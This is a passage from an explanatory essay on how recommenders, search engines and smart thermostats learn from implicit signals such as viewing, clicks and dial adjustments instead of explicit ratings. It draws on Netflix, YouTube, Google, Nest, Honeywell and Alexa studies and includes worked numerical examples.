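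Samuelson (2017) reported in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* that thumbs brought in 200% more ratings than stars, or three times as many, in a 2016 test with hundreds of thousands of users. Each thumb carries less information than a star rating, because a choice between two options carries at most one bit and a choice among five at most 2.3. The larger number of thumbs could still carry slightly more information in total, 3 bits for every 2.3. Real ratings cluster on a few answers, which lowers both figures.

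The test compared two ways of asking for ratings, and Netflix recommended titles to people throughout. It suggests that the number of ratings people give depends a lot on how much thought a rating takes. Ratings also never disappeared from the system, and in late 2025 Netflix's help pages still listed them beside viewing history when describing its recommender.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

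YouTube's star ratings had a different weakness. A chart the company published in 2009 showed that the overwhelming majority of its videos had five stars. YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* said, "Great videos prompt action; anything less prompts indifference," and asked whether thumbs would work better. YouTube later adopted thumbs.

In 2008, YouTube had barely any personalised recommendations. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company's own history, describes a system that ranked videos by popularity on one big "Trending" page, which few people used. YouTube then built a recommender that compared each person's viewing with that of similar viewers.

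By 2011, YouTube had learned that clicks were an unreliable signal for recommendations because people often clicked on a video and didn't watch it. In its example, someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match keeps opening videos of fans talking about the match in their bedrooms, and each unwanted video counts as another click. YouTube added watch time to the recommender in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it thought the remaining views were worth more.

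*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a recommendation system built on neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples. YouTube collected survey responses and thumbs ratings, but it trained the network on viewing history, counting a completed video as a positive example. Explicit feedback would not have been enough on its own, because there was orders of magnitude less of it than viewing history, and it was extremely sparse for obscure videos.

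Newer models still emphasise viewing behaviour. In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker described a YouTube recommender that is built on Google's Gemini language model and trained partly on the sequences in which people watch videos.

### Learning from viewing alone

A service that infers preferences from viewing has to decide what to conclude when someone doesn't watch something. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) gave an influential answer in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. They were building a television recommender from anonymised viewing records and had no way to ask viewers for ratings.

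Their method separates preference from confidence. If a person has watched any of a show, the preference p is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The confidence c′ depends on the amount watched, r, where 1 means one full viewing:

c′ = 1 + αr

(The prime distinguishes it from the correction rate, c.) The constant α sets how quickly confidence grows, and 40 worked well in their experiments.

Suppose Anna has watched one crime series twice, watched 70% of another, and never watched a third. For simplicity, a single number, y, represents how strongly each series appeals to crime fans.

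| Series | Amount watched, r | Preference, p | Confidence, 1 + 40r | Crime appeal, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 2 | 1 | 81 | 1.0 |
| Nightshift | 0.7 | 1 | 29 | 0.8 |
| Coldwater | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The method looks for a number x, Anna's taste for crime, such that x times y comes close to p for every series. It squares each error and multiplies it by the confidence, so a mistake about *Harbour* costs 81 times as much as an equal one about *Coldwater*. The best x is:

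x = (81 × 1.0 + 29 × 0.8) / (81 × 1.0² + 29 × 0.8² + 1 × 0.9²) ≈ 1.04

Anna's predicted preference for *Coldwater* is then 1.04 × 0.9, or about 0.93, and the service recommends it although the record shows a 0. With equal confidence in all three entries, the prediction would drop to 0.66.

The real method typically gives every person and every show between 20 and 200 numbers. It estimates them all from the viewing records, without any ready-made scores for crime appeal. It calculates the people's numbers while holding the shows' fixed, then does the reverse, and usually repeats this about ten times. An extra term discourages large numbers, so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the data.

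Low confidence in the zeros matters because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a viewer who didn't watch a show may dislike it, may not know it exists or may have been busy when it was on. Viewers can also miss a recommendation that they were shown. In an interview covered by PPC Land in September 2026, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, described a viewer who seemed to be missing a creator's new videos. With the viewer's permission, his team checked the logs and found that YouTube had recommended the uploads 19 times without the viewer noticing.

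Hu and colleagues keep every zero but give it little weight. They can't discard the zeros because most of the evidence of dislike is somewhere among them, and a model trained only on what people watched would have nothing but positive examples. Their method is more careful than the thermostat that counts Anna's silence as approval, but they chose α because it predicted well, without finding out how many unwatched shows people dislike.

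Positive entries can be wrong too. If Anna turns off a series in disgust after watching a tenth of it, r is 0.1, p is 1 and the confidence is 5, so the basic method records a weak liking. Hu and colleagues allow for a minimum amount of viewing before p becomes 1. This would remove the error, but p would then be 0, the same as for shows she has never heard of.

They also mention viewers who have fallen asleep, or who watch a programme only because it follows the last one on the same channel. A service that starts the next episode automatically should produce more viewing of this sort, so acting first removes a request and can also add a record that looks like a preference.

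### Who rates and who answers

Explicit ratings are easier to interpret, but the people who give them are not a random sample. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues showed that, in one set of numerical ratings, the chance of a rating being missing depended on what it would have been, a pattern statisticians call "missing not at random". People mostly watch films they expect to like, and they are less likely to rate the ones they didn't like.

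Suppose 1,000 people see a film and half of them like it. If 4% of the satisfied viewers rate it and 1% of the others do, the service receives 20 good ratings and 5 bad ones. The film appears to please 80% of its audience instead of 50%.

Surveys let a service choose whom to ask. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they choose four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on the responses to predict how other viewers would have answered. Arab News reported that YouTube used these predictions to promote videos people would rank among the best they had recently watched. The model serves much the same purpose as a reward model in RLHF.

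YouTube tests the model by keeping some survey responses out of its training and comparing them with the model's predictions. This is a sound test of the model's accuracy for people who answer the surveys, but it can't measure accuracy for people who never answer them.

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Google researchers Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues measured how much those groups can differ on a large commercial recommender that they do not name. Users answered roughly 2% of its satisfaction surveys, and the response rate rose with the satisfaction score.

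The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom answer. They used a second model to estimate the chance of a response from details such as the user's recent activity, the topic and the time of day, and weighted each answer in inverse proportion to that chance. In the film example, each good rating would stand for 25 people and each bad one for 100, which restores the true 500 of each. The researchers also capped the weights to keep a few rare answers from dominating.

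In a live test, the new model reduced unsatisfying viewing overall. Users who rarely responded benefited most, while those who responded most often had a slightly worse experience. So the missing answers had been distorting what people saw, and the weighting partly corrected the distortion.

The second model can't recover all the missing information, because its inputs include the topic and the device but not whether a viewer who didn't respond was unhappy. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers of the film look identical in the log, the model gives both groups the same 2.5% chance of responding, and the estimate stays at 80%.

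Answers are even scarcer on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that the service shows a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", on about 0.5% of views, and that people answer fewer than 2% of the time. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the far larger volume of behavioural data would overwhelm these answers, so the researchers used them to train a separate part of the model. User satisfaction rose in tests on live traffic, and Kuaishou deployed the system. Rare explicit signals can therefore still be useful if designers keep behavioural data from overwhelming them.

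### When a recommender learns from its own recommendations

Viewing records have their own selection problem, because people can watch only what they come across. Wang et al. (2020) describe ratings data as a mixture of two processes, one determining which films a person discovers and the other which of those the person likes. A standard model does not separate the two. Their method first estimates which films each user was likely to come across, then uses those estimates to correct the estimates of taste.

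The recommender controls much of that discovery. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) warns that, partly for this reason, old logs are an unreliable test of a new recommender. It cites Chaney and colleagues (2018) on the problem, which also affects bail records.

Suppose Anna likes comedies and documentaries equally and watches one in ten of the titles her home page recommends. By chance, 600 of her first 1,000 recommendations are comedies and 400 are documentaries, so she watches 60 comedies and 40 documentaries. A service that relied only on her viewing history would wrongly infer that she prefers comedies.

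If it then divided the home page in proportion to her viewing, comedy would stay at 60% and nothing would correct the mistake. If it gave extra weight to her apparent favourite, for example by dividing the page in proportion to the square of her viewing, comedy's share would rise to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, even though Anna's taste had not changed.

The service can avoid this by dividing the number of programmes she watched in each genre by the number it showed her, which gives 10% for both. But once comedy fills 96% of the page, only about 38 of each 1,000 recommendations are documentaries, and she watches around four. An estimate based on four programmes is poor, and the service can't make one at all for a genre it never shows. As in the apple-tasting problem, it has to keep offering some things it doesn't expect her to choose.

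To guard against the loop, YouTube's engineers trained the model on all watches, not just those that came from recommendations, according to *Covington 2016*, a set of notes on their paper. When people follow a friend's link or search for an unfamiliar subject, they provide evidence the recommender didn't select. This helps less as recommendations account for more of what people watch.

### Telling YouTube that it was wrong

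Viewers can also correct the recommender directly. YouTube offers "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons, and viewers can dislike a video or delete it from their history. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested whether these controls worked.

More than 20,000 volunteers installed Mozilla's browser extension, which ran a randomised experiment on them, according to Mozilla's partner Thoughtworks. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* compared YouTube's controls by the rate of bad recommendations, meaning those similar to a video the volunteer had already rejected. The controls varied in effectiveness, and Mozilla found that people didn't always understand what each one did. Slashdot's *Mozilla* reported in its headline that the dislike button "largely fails" to stop unwanted recommendations.

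Mozilla's measure assumes that people who reject a video want fewer videos like it. Someone who disliked a cookery video for its terrible sound might be happy to see another on the same dish. Even so, the experiment shows a gap in the model of Anna's heating, which assumes that the assistant uses every correction. If a service largely ignores a correction, the user's effort is wasted, and they may reasonably stop making corrections.

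Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, wrote that relatively little was known about how well YouTube's feedback buttons worked or how many users knew about and trusted them. They tested the buttons with automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic. This method can measure how YouTube responds to a correction, but not how often people would make one, because the accounts press the buttons whenever they are programmed to.

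In late 2025 YouTube tried moving the dislike button on Shorts, its short videos, into a menu and merging it with "Not interested", as Attack of the Fanboy reported. On 25 June 2026 it announced that it was removing the dislike button from Shorts and replacing the thumbs-up with a heart.

YouTube argued in *How we're updating the YouTube Shorts experience* that a dislike was too vague, since it could mean anything from poor audio to "not my cup of tea". Viewers can still open a menu and choose "Not interested", and YouTube now asks them why, according to PPC Land. YouTube cited experiments in which simpler controls made it easier to give specific feedback, but didn't disclose the experiments' size or length.

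An answer that includes a reason is more informative than a dislike alone, but it takes more taps, and Netflix's experience suggests that people give fewer ratings when rating is harder. Whether YouTube gains or loses information depends on how many of the viewers who would have tapped a thumb icon will open the menu instead, a figure it has not published. Swiping to the next video is still the easiest way to reject a Short.

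Long videos still have a dislike button. In October 2026 some viewers found it hidden in a menu, but Schenck (2026) reported in *Put down your pitchforks* that Google had confirmed this happened only on people's own uploads. Beaupré said in his September interview that likes and dislikes may carry more information on a phone, where they are easier to give, than on a television. He also said that the weight of each signal varies between people and over time, and that YouTube had taken care not to treat a lack of comments as a lack of interest when comments were disabled.

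### Why explicit ratings are scarce

The best-supported explanation is that rating was always rare. In 2009, when much viewing on YouTube began with a search, viewers already left most videos they didn't love unrated. The low response to surveys also supports this explanation, since most people don't answer even when asked directly. Recommendations can't have caused this reluctance, because it existed before them.

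Companies' own decisions matter nearly as much. Kuaishou shows its question on only one view in 200, because the questions interrupt people, and viewers answer at most one in 50 of those. Netflix removed its stars and YouTube removed a button, although Netflix's replacement brought in more ratings. Streaming also made ratings less necessary, since Netflix no longer needed one to learn that somebody had watched a film.

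Netflix and YouTube provide little evidence that people stopped rating because the services began to act before being asked. Neither company has published ratings per hour watched over the years, so it isn't clear that the rate fell. Viewers rate something after watching it, so they have as much to rate after a good recommendation as after a successful search.

In 2008, most of YouTube's viewing came from searches or links shared elsewhere. YouTube has since reported that recommendations drive more viewing than searches or channel subscriptions do. A smaller share of viewing now starts with a search, which is an explicit signal in the viewer's own words.

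A smaller share need not mean fewer searches, because people watch far more video than they did in 2008. Viewers may also never have thought to search for many of the videos they are recommended, such as the old American football highlights that YouTube recommended to one of its engineers. To separate lost searches from extra viewing, YouTube would need to remove recommendations from some viewers' home pages and compare those viewers with the rest.

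## Search engines: satisfied users who do not click

A search starts with an explicit signal, the query, but search engines long relied on an implicit one, the click, to learn whether the results were any good. They began to lose that signal when they put weather forecasts and phone numbers on the results page, because many people then got what they wanted without clicking. Netflix, by contrast, gained a signal when it moved from DVDs to streaming, because it could record what people watched.

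### What a click reveals

Even when people do click, their choice depends partly on where a result appears. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of 29 students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often, but were far more likely to click the top one first.

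Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tested whether students favored the first result because of its position or because Google had put the better result first. They secretly altered the rankings for some of a second group of 22 students, either swapping the top two results or reversing the whole page. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. With the top two swapped, students clicked on the first result alone 15 times and the second alone once when the judges preferred the first. When the judges preferred the second, students clicked on the first alone 10 times and the second alone 7 times. The researchers calculated that such a strong effect would appear by chance about three times in 1,000 if position made no difference.

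Relevance also affected where students clicked. Those who saw the reversed page clicked further down, at position 4.0 on average instead of 2.7. But they also chose worse results, so a click shows only that a result looked better than the others the person had noticed.

The results people skip are more informative. Someone who clicks on the third result has probably seen the second and rejected it, since people mostly read down the page. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 81% of the time, close to the 90% rate at which the judges agreed with each other. But these comparisons can only favor a lower result over a higher one, so a ranking system trained on them tends to reverse the list.

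### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, corrected for position by inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability that a person looks at the result (the propensity). Christakopoulou and colleagues' correction for unanswered surveys works on the same principle.

Suppose 1,000 people search for how to bleed a radiator. Guide A is at the top of the page, where 90% of them look at it, and guide B is in fifth place, where 30% do. A would suit 40% of the searchers and B would suit 60%. If people click on every suitable guide they see, A gets 360 clicks and B gets 180, so A seems twice as useful. Dividing by the viewing probabilities gives:

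A: 360 / 0.9 = 400

B: 180 / 0.3 = 600

These are the numbers of people each guide would actually suit.

A search engine can estimate how likely people are to look at each position by moving results around. If result A gets 360 clicks in first place but 120 in fifth, people look at fifth place a third as often. Joachims and his co-authors did this for a week on a working search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. The least noticed position had about 12% of the top position's chance of being seen. They then trained a ranking system on weighted clicks, and it beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live comparison.

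The correction fails for anything the engine never shows. If a guide C would suit everyone but never appears, it has no clicks and a viewing probability of zero, and zero divided by zero gives no estimate. The estimate is also unreliable when the probability is tiny. If one person in 1,000 sees C, a single click counts as 1,000, so the estimate varies widely. Capping the weights, as Christakopoulou and colleagues did, steadies the estimate but reintroduces some of the bias.

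The method also assumes that people click on useful results when they see them. It can tolerate some random misclicks, but the assumption fails when the answer appears on the results page itself. If 500 people read on the results page how to bleed their radiators, they have no reason to click, so the method has no clicks from them to reweight.

### Good abandonment

Search researchers call a query abandoned when the person neither clicks on a result nor searches again. They generally took this as a sign of failure, whereas the thermostat records Anna's silence as approval. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that this was often a mistake, because the results page had already met the person's need. They called such cases good abandonment.

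The three Google researchers randomly sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from a week of the company's 2008 logs. They counted a query as abandoned if no click or further query followed within 24 hours. They read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. "Weather New York" could be a good abandonment, but "free ringtones" could not, because the person presumably wanted to download something. The table shows the share of abandoned queries that were definitely or possibly answerable this way.

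| Country | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits, and they are shares of abandoned queries, not of all searches. The researchers then checked the pages Google returned, which on average clearly or possibly contained the answer to 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. Phones loaded websites slowly in 2008, which may be why people used them for questions with short answers.

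The researchers were guessing what strangers had wanted, and they gave an example of how they could guess wrong. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched on his phone for the name of one of the teams, IUPUI, to find out what the letters stood for. He saw the university's name on the results page and put the phone away. Under the study's rules, his search would have counted as an attempt to find the university's website, and his abandonment as a bad one.

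Asking people why they didn't click is more reliable. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed searchers about past abandonments and also asked for their reasons as they abandoned a search. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction. A search engine would therefore be wrong to count all abandonments as failures or all of them as successes.

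### Time on screen

Surveys can't cover billions of searches, so researchers looked for other behavior that could replace the click. In *Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search*, Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues (2014) measured how long each result stayed on a phone's screen. Because a phone shows only a few results at once, this time roughly indicates what someone is reading. The share of time a result spent on screen correlated at about 0.7 with the share of time people spent looking at it.

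Researchers gave 24 people search tasks on a phone fitted with an eye tracker, varied whether the answer on the page was relevant, and asked for a satisfaction rating from one to seven after each task. Irrelevant answers stayed on screen longer, though the researchers had expected people to dismiss them quickly. Short answers, such as share prices, stayed on screen for 3.6 seconds when irrelevant and 2.0 seconds when relevant. People may have needed to read the whole answer to find out that it didn't help.

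People's behavior after seeing the answer was a better guide to their satisfaction. After an irrelevant answer, they scrolled further and spent 56% of their viewing time on results below the answer, compared with 32% after a relevant one. Average satisfaction was 5.1 with irrelevant answers and 6.3 with relevant ones. Lagun and colleagues could tell which behavior indicated dissatisfaction only because they had the satisfaction ratings and had chosen which answers would be irrelevant.

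The user's next query is another possible substitute for clicks. *Learning Optimal Card Ranking from Query Reformulation* (2016) points out that a weather card can be relevant without being clicked, and proposes judging cards' relevance by how people rephrase their searches. This method only works if the user entered a query in the first place.

### Cards that appear before a query

Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana also removed the query, by showing cards with traffic, sports scores or news that the software predicted the user would want. Shokouhi and Guo (2015) wrote in *From Queries to Cards* that very little was known about how people interacted with such systems. They ranked the cards using people's past searches.

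The cards therefore depended on requests that people had made elsewhere. If the cards had replaced those searches, they would have removed some of the data they relied on, but people were still searching. Guo and Song (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Viewing Behavior*, studied 500,000 Cortana users who saw 3.2 million screens of cards and made 6.6 million searches on their phones over a month in 2015. The study had no comparison group without cards, so its figures don't show how many searches the cards had replaced.

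People clicked on cards at most a tenth as often as on search results. Shokouhi and Guo had counted a card as satisfying if someone viewed it for over 30 seconds, a threshold borrowed from the time people spend on a web page after clicking. Guo and Song, then at Microsoft, looked for a better measure. They took two card-ranking systems, one of which they had already found to be better using other measures, and ran both on 1.3 million users for a week. They then repeatedly drew random samples of users and checked how often each measure of satisfaction favored the better system.

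With 10,000 users from each group, clicks identified the right system 82% of the time. Counting either a click or a view of at least ten seconds raised this to 95%, so time on screen made up for much of the information lost when satisfied users don't click, at least for comparing two versions of a product. But with ten users from each group, the combined measure was right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A signal this noisy can improve the shared model, but it is very weak evidence of whether Anna wanted this morning's traffic card.

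Raw viewing time also depended on the card's size, its position and the type of information, since a news story takes longer to read than a share price. Guo and Song got their best results by setting a separate threshold for each type of card, based on how long people looked at it before clicking and then reading on. So even their measure for people who didn't click relied on the few who did, and those people may have different habits.

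Nobody asked the Cortana users whether they were satisfied. The test shows that long views were more common with a system the company already considered better, which is weaker evidence than Lagun and colleagues' ratings. The test also doesn't rule out that people spent longer on a card because it was unhelpful, a problem those ratings revealed.

### Clicks under AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews, which place an AI-written summary above many search results, have made the missing click a much larger problem. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let an app record their browsing in March 2025, and 18% of their Google searches produced a summary. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of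 visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because the searches with summaries were of a different kind from those without. Google produced summaries for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of searches with one or two. Someone who types a full question may need only a sentence in reply, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website.

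Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen describe an experiment in ProMarket in which over 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026 that randomly kept or removed the summaries for two weeks. When a summary appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. PPC Land reported that clicks on advertisements stayed flat. According to MediaCat's *Study*, the summaries had no measurable effect on how often people searched and did not make users more satisfied.

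Removing the summaries at random is a form of hold-out, and it revealed clicks that would otherwise have been missing from the record. It doesn't show what the missing clicks meant, because the click record would look the same whether most people got the same information with less effort and were as content as before, or some got a quicker answer while others accepted a worse one and the two effects cancelled out.

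*Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the summaries were driving over 10% more queries of the types that show them. His figure covers only those types of queries, while the experiment counted all of its participants' searches, so the two needn't conflict. If Pichai's figure reflects new questions, Google is gaining explicit signals about what people want while losing clicks that showed which pages helped them. But people also search again when an answer doesn't help, and a count of queries doesn't distinguish those repeat searches from new questions.

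The hardest case is a wrong answer that people believe. Suppose a summary gives the wrong closing time for a shop. Anna reads it and puts her phone away without scrolling further or rephrasing her question, just as she would if the time were right. Clicks, time on screen and later queries would not reveal the error, and neither would a satisfaction survey she answered before finding the shop closed. Paid judges could catch it by checking the shop's hours, but they help less when the right answer depends on who is asking.

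## Nest and Alexa: fewer instructions in the automated home

People can ignore a recommended film or search result, but a thermostat changes the room they are sitting in. They should notice some of its mistakes quickly, and can usually correct them by turning a dial. The Nest thermostat, on sale since 2011, is the closest product on the market to Anna's heating assistant. In 2020, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, began to switch off lights and lower the heating without a spoken request.

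### A schedule built from a week of adjustments

The first Nest cost $249 when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Yang and Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* describes it as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Owners adjusted the temperature as they liked for about a week. A feature called Auto-Schedule then turned those adjustments into a timetable, which it revised as owners made further changes. A second feature, Auto-Away, switched to an energy-saving temperature when a motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours.

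At first, the Nest thermostat added every adjustment to its schedule. Once the schedule had settled, Google explains, a change had to recur on more than one day to affect it. Google's example is someone who starts getting up half an hour earlier and adjusts the thermostat each morning. This rule prevents a single adjustment on a chilly evening from changing the schedule, but it also means the thermostat needs more evidence when a good schedule has given people less reason to adjust it.

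A thermostat that needs repeated corrections can take much longer to adapt to someone who seldom makes them. Suppose it needs the same correction on two evenings in a row, and Anna corrects each wrong setting with probability c = 0.3. She would wait (1 + c)/c² evenings on average, or about 14, compared with 3.3 if one correction were enough. At c = 0.05, the average wait would be 420 evenings instead of 20. Google hasn't published the exact rule, so these figures only illustrate how the wait grows.

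### More input at first

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households between February and September 2012, and in ten of the households someone also kept a diary for three weeks. Owners initially gave the Nest more input than they had given their old thermostats. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of changing the setting, but she found the Nest easy to adjust. Another owner kept a tablet by the bed and used it to turn up the heat when he woke up freezing. In the worked model, Anna already asks every time she wants something, so the model does not include this initial increase.

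Some of the extra adjustments had little to do with comfort. One man changed the temperature constantly in the first week "because it was fun to do", then found that the thermostat had learned a chaotic schedule. He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Like the human in an assistance game, he chose his actions partly for what they would teach the thermostat, which in his case meant giving it less data. Another owner wrote the schedule himself because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, who he believed set the temperature needlessly high or low.

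A third man's pregnant daughter came to stay. She disliked hot weather, so the family turned the temperature down, and the Nest treated the change as a new daily routine. He had been pleased with the thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He told the researchers, "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions."

Turning the dial is an explicit signal about the temperature a person wants now. It is only an implicit signal about next week, which the person wasn't trying to address. The father's adjustment didn't show who wanted the cooler room, why, or how long she was staying. Waiting for a repeated change wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a guest who stays for a fortnight can lead to the same change every day. The father could have explained the situation in a sentence, but the thermostat couldn't take one as input. Yang and Newman proposed letting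 people flag such changes as exceptions.

So the Nest lacked information even while its owners gave it plenty of input. In the worked model, a request removes all uncertainty about what Anna wants, but only for the evening she makes it.

Owners also had trouble working out what their corrections had taught the thermostat. One couple's Auto-Away kept coming on while they were at home, so they pressed the Nest to show they were still there. Later, Auto-Away stopped coming on when they went out. The husband guessed they had pressed the Nest too often, but months later he decided the thermostat was in the wrong place. Another man, working at home, found that Auto-Away had let the temperature reach about 80°F (27°C). He turned the feature off, then walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours in case it still had him registered as out.

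Participants were split on how well the Nest learned. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these nine kept regular hours. Eight said it learned badly.

### A year later

Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, returned to nine of the households in August and September 2013, 12 to 21 months after the thermostats were installed, and interviewed 15 people. Many couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule or at the Energy History, a log of when the heating and cooling had run. Many had stopped checking or editing them more than six months earlier. Only two people said they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy.

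Most of them still changed the temperature directly. One said they just used it "as a regular thermostat". The Nest learns from these changes, so it was still getting its main input, although another owner said he had very little adjusting left to do. The researchers didn't count adjustments, so nobody can say how far the number fell.

One man's two interviews show how hard it is to explain the decline. After less than two months, he said the novelty had "kind of worn off", which could happen with any gadget. After 15 months, he said the Nest had learned his household's tastes so well that he no longer thought about it, and that it was perhaps "almost working too well". The hypothesis about preemptive assistants predicts the second explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a comparison group with an equally attractive thermostat that didn't learn.

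Other owners had come to trust the Nest without checking it. One hadn't looked at his schedule for about a year and said, "I just have faith in it." When asked why, he said it was computerised and lit up when he put his hand near it. Some people had thought of improvements to their schedules and then forgotten about them. One woman learned during the interview that her Nest had been running while she was out. She said she might start checking it before leaving, then admitted she wouldn't.

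The researchers had asked people to look at their current schedules and energy records, and five of them got a surprise:

- One man set his Nest to "Away" when he left for the weekend, and it cooled the empty house to 80°F. On ordinary days he let the empty house reach 85°F (29°C). He had never changed the Away temperature since installing the thermostat.
- Another had checked his phone after leaving on a Friday and seen that the Nest was in Away mode. The cooling had come back on anyway.
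- A couple believed that the Nest knew what temperature they liked at each time of day. One of their two thermostats had no schedule at all, although its learning function was on.

Yang and colleagues think that these people would not have found the problems without the interviews.

Owners may correct a Nest more often than the interviews suggest, because the interviews could turn up only mistakes that nobody had fixed yet. Two of the three examples also happened in empty houses, where nobody could feel the temperature. The man who was cooling his empty house at weekends had noticed within hours, a year earlier, that his home was too hot to work in. His correction rate was probably close to 1 for a stifling room and close to zero for an empty house.

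Even people who are at home can miss a mistake. Yang and colleagues also studied 16 users of conventional thermostats. One of them normally turned the heating up from 64°F to 70°F (18°C to 21°C) when she got home. She once forgot to, and realised only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. She wrote in her diary that people can evidently tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they recognise.

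The Nest should be compared with these older thermostats, which also received few instructions. One owner reviewed her programmed schedule twice a year. Another never learned to program his and often waited up to two hours for the house to cool. If people were already tolerating discomfort before the Nest arrived, it replaced fewer requests than Anna's 100 a month would suggest.

The samples were small and unusual. Eighteen of the 19 main users in the first study were men, and most participants were fairly affluent and keen on technology. The households that agreed to a second round may also have differed from the ten that did not take part. Still, most of these users stopped monitoring their thermostats, even though people who buy a $249 thermostat because they find it exciting should be among the most likely to keep checking it.

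Newer Nests depend less on the dial. According to Google, the current model also uses the phone's location and a motion sensor to time changes. Google advises people whose routine has changed significantly to erase what the thermostat has learned. A reset explicitly signals that the old pattern no longer applies, which a single turn of the dial can't do. But people won't think to reset the thermostat until they realise that its schedule is out of date.

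### Overrides in 372 homes

In a much larger experiment, people often corrected their thermostats. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, recruited 1,385 Californian households and offered a random half a free Honeywell smart thermostat. They obtained 3,967,558 records from 372 of the homes that installed one, covering July 2012 to January 2013. The records include room temperatures and the state of the heating as well as people's actions. On average, a household had 3.7 scheduled temperature changes a day and overrode the schedule 1.7 times a day.

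The people in these homes had written the schedules themselves. The thermostat learned how quickly the house warmed up and cooled down, but it didn't predict what temperature anyone wanted. The overrides therefore departed from people's own earlier instructions, usually by making the house warmer than planned when the heating was on and colder when the cooling was on. Brandon and colleagues think these overrides are why the thermostats produced no detectable saving in electricity or gas, although engineers had predicted savings of 1.3% and 4.0%.

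Nobody recorded which scheduled settings were wrong, so the override rate can't be treated as a correction rate. Some overrides were planned rather than corrections. A small number of households programmed about 55°F (13°C) every morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and then overrode it whenever they came home, presumably because they left at a regular time and returned at an irregular one. A system that learned to heat the house at their average hour of return would often heat an empty house.

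The experiment doesn't contradict the Nest interviews. Its thermostat logs end within about seven months of the first installations, before the period when Yang and colleagues found that people had lost interest, and they come from a device that left the predicting to its users. The logs do show that people will correct their heating often when they can feel the result and have the controls on their phone. Anna's correction rate of 0.05 would be surprisingly low for a household like those in the experiment, at least while its members are at home and awake.

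The Honeywell thermostat also partly addressed the problem of the visiting daughter. When someone overrode the schedule with a setting that used less energy, it displayed a prompt asking whether to make the change permanent. The reply would distinguish a temporary need from a new routine. But the prompt appeared only for changes that saved energy, and most overrides used more, so most didn't trigger it.

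### Alexa's hunches

Alexa's first predictions about the home also came as questions. In 2018 Amazon introduced Hunches, guesses that a device is not in its usual state. In Amazon's example, a person says good night, and Alexa replies that the living room light is on and asks whether to turn it off. Alexa acted only after the person agreed, aloud or by tapping a notification, according to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*. Each hunch could therefore produce an explicit yes or no.

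In September 2020, Amazon announced in *Coming Soon* (2020) that customers would be able to let Alexa act on its hunches without asking. It could turn off lights, start a robot vacuum or change the heating when it judged that people were out or asleep. Grossman's *Now Available* (2020) reports that the feature was ready for lights, plugs, switches and thermostats by December. Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off* explains that suggestions are on by default, but customers have to turn on automatic actions themselves.

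Permission to act automatically is an explicit signal, but users give it only once. Suppose Anna leaves her kitchen light on ten nights a month. While Alexa asks each time whether to turn it off, it can collect ten answers, including a "no" on the night her sister is coming home late. After Anna switches to automatic actions, a single "yes" covers every night, and Alexa can detect the exception only if somebody turns the light back on.

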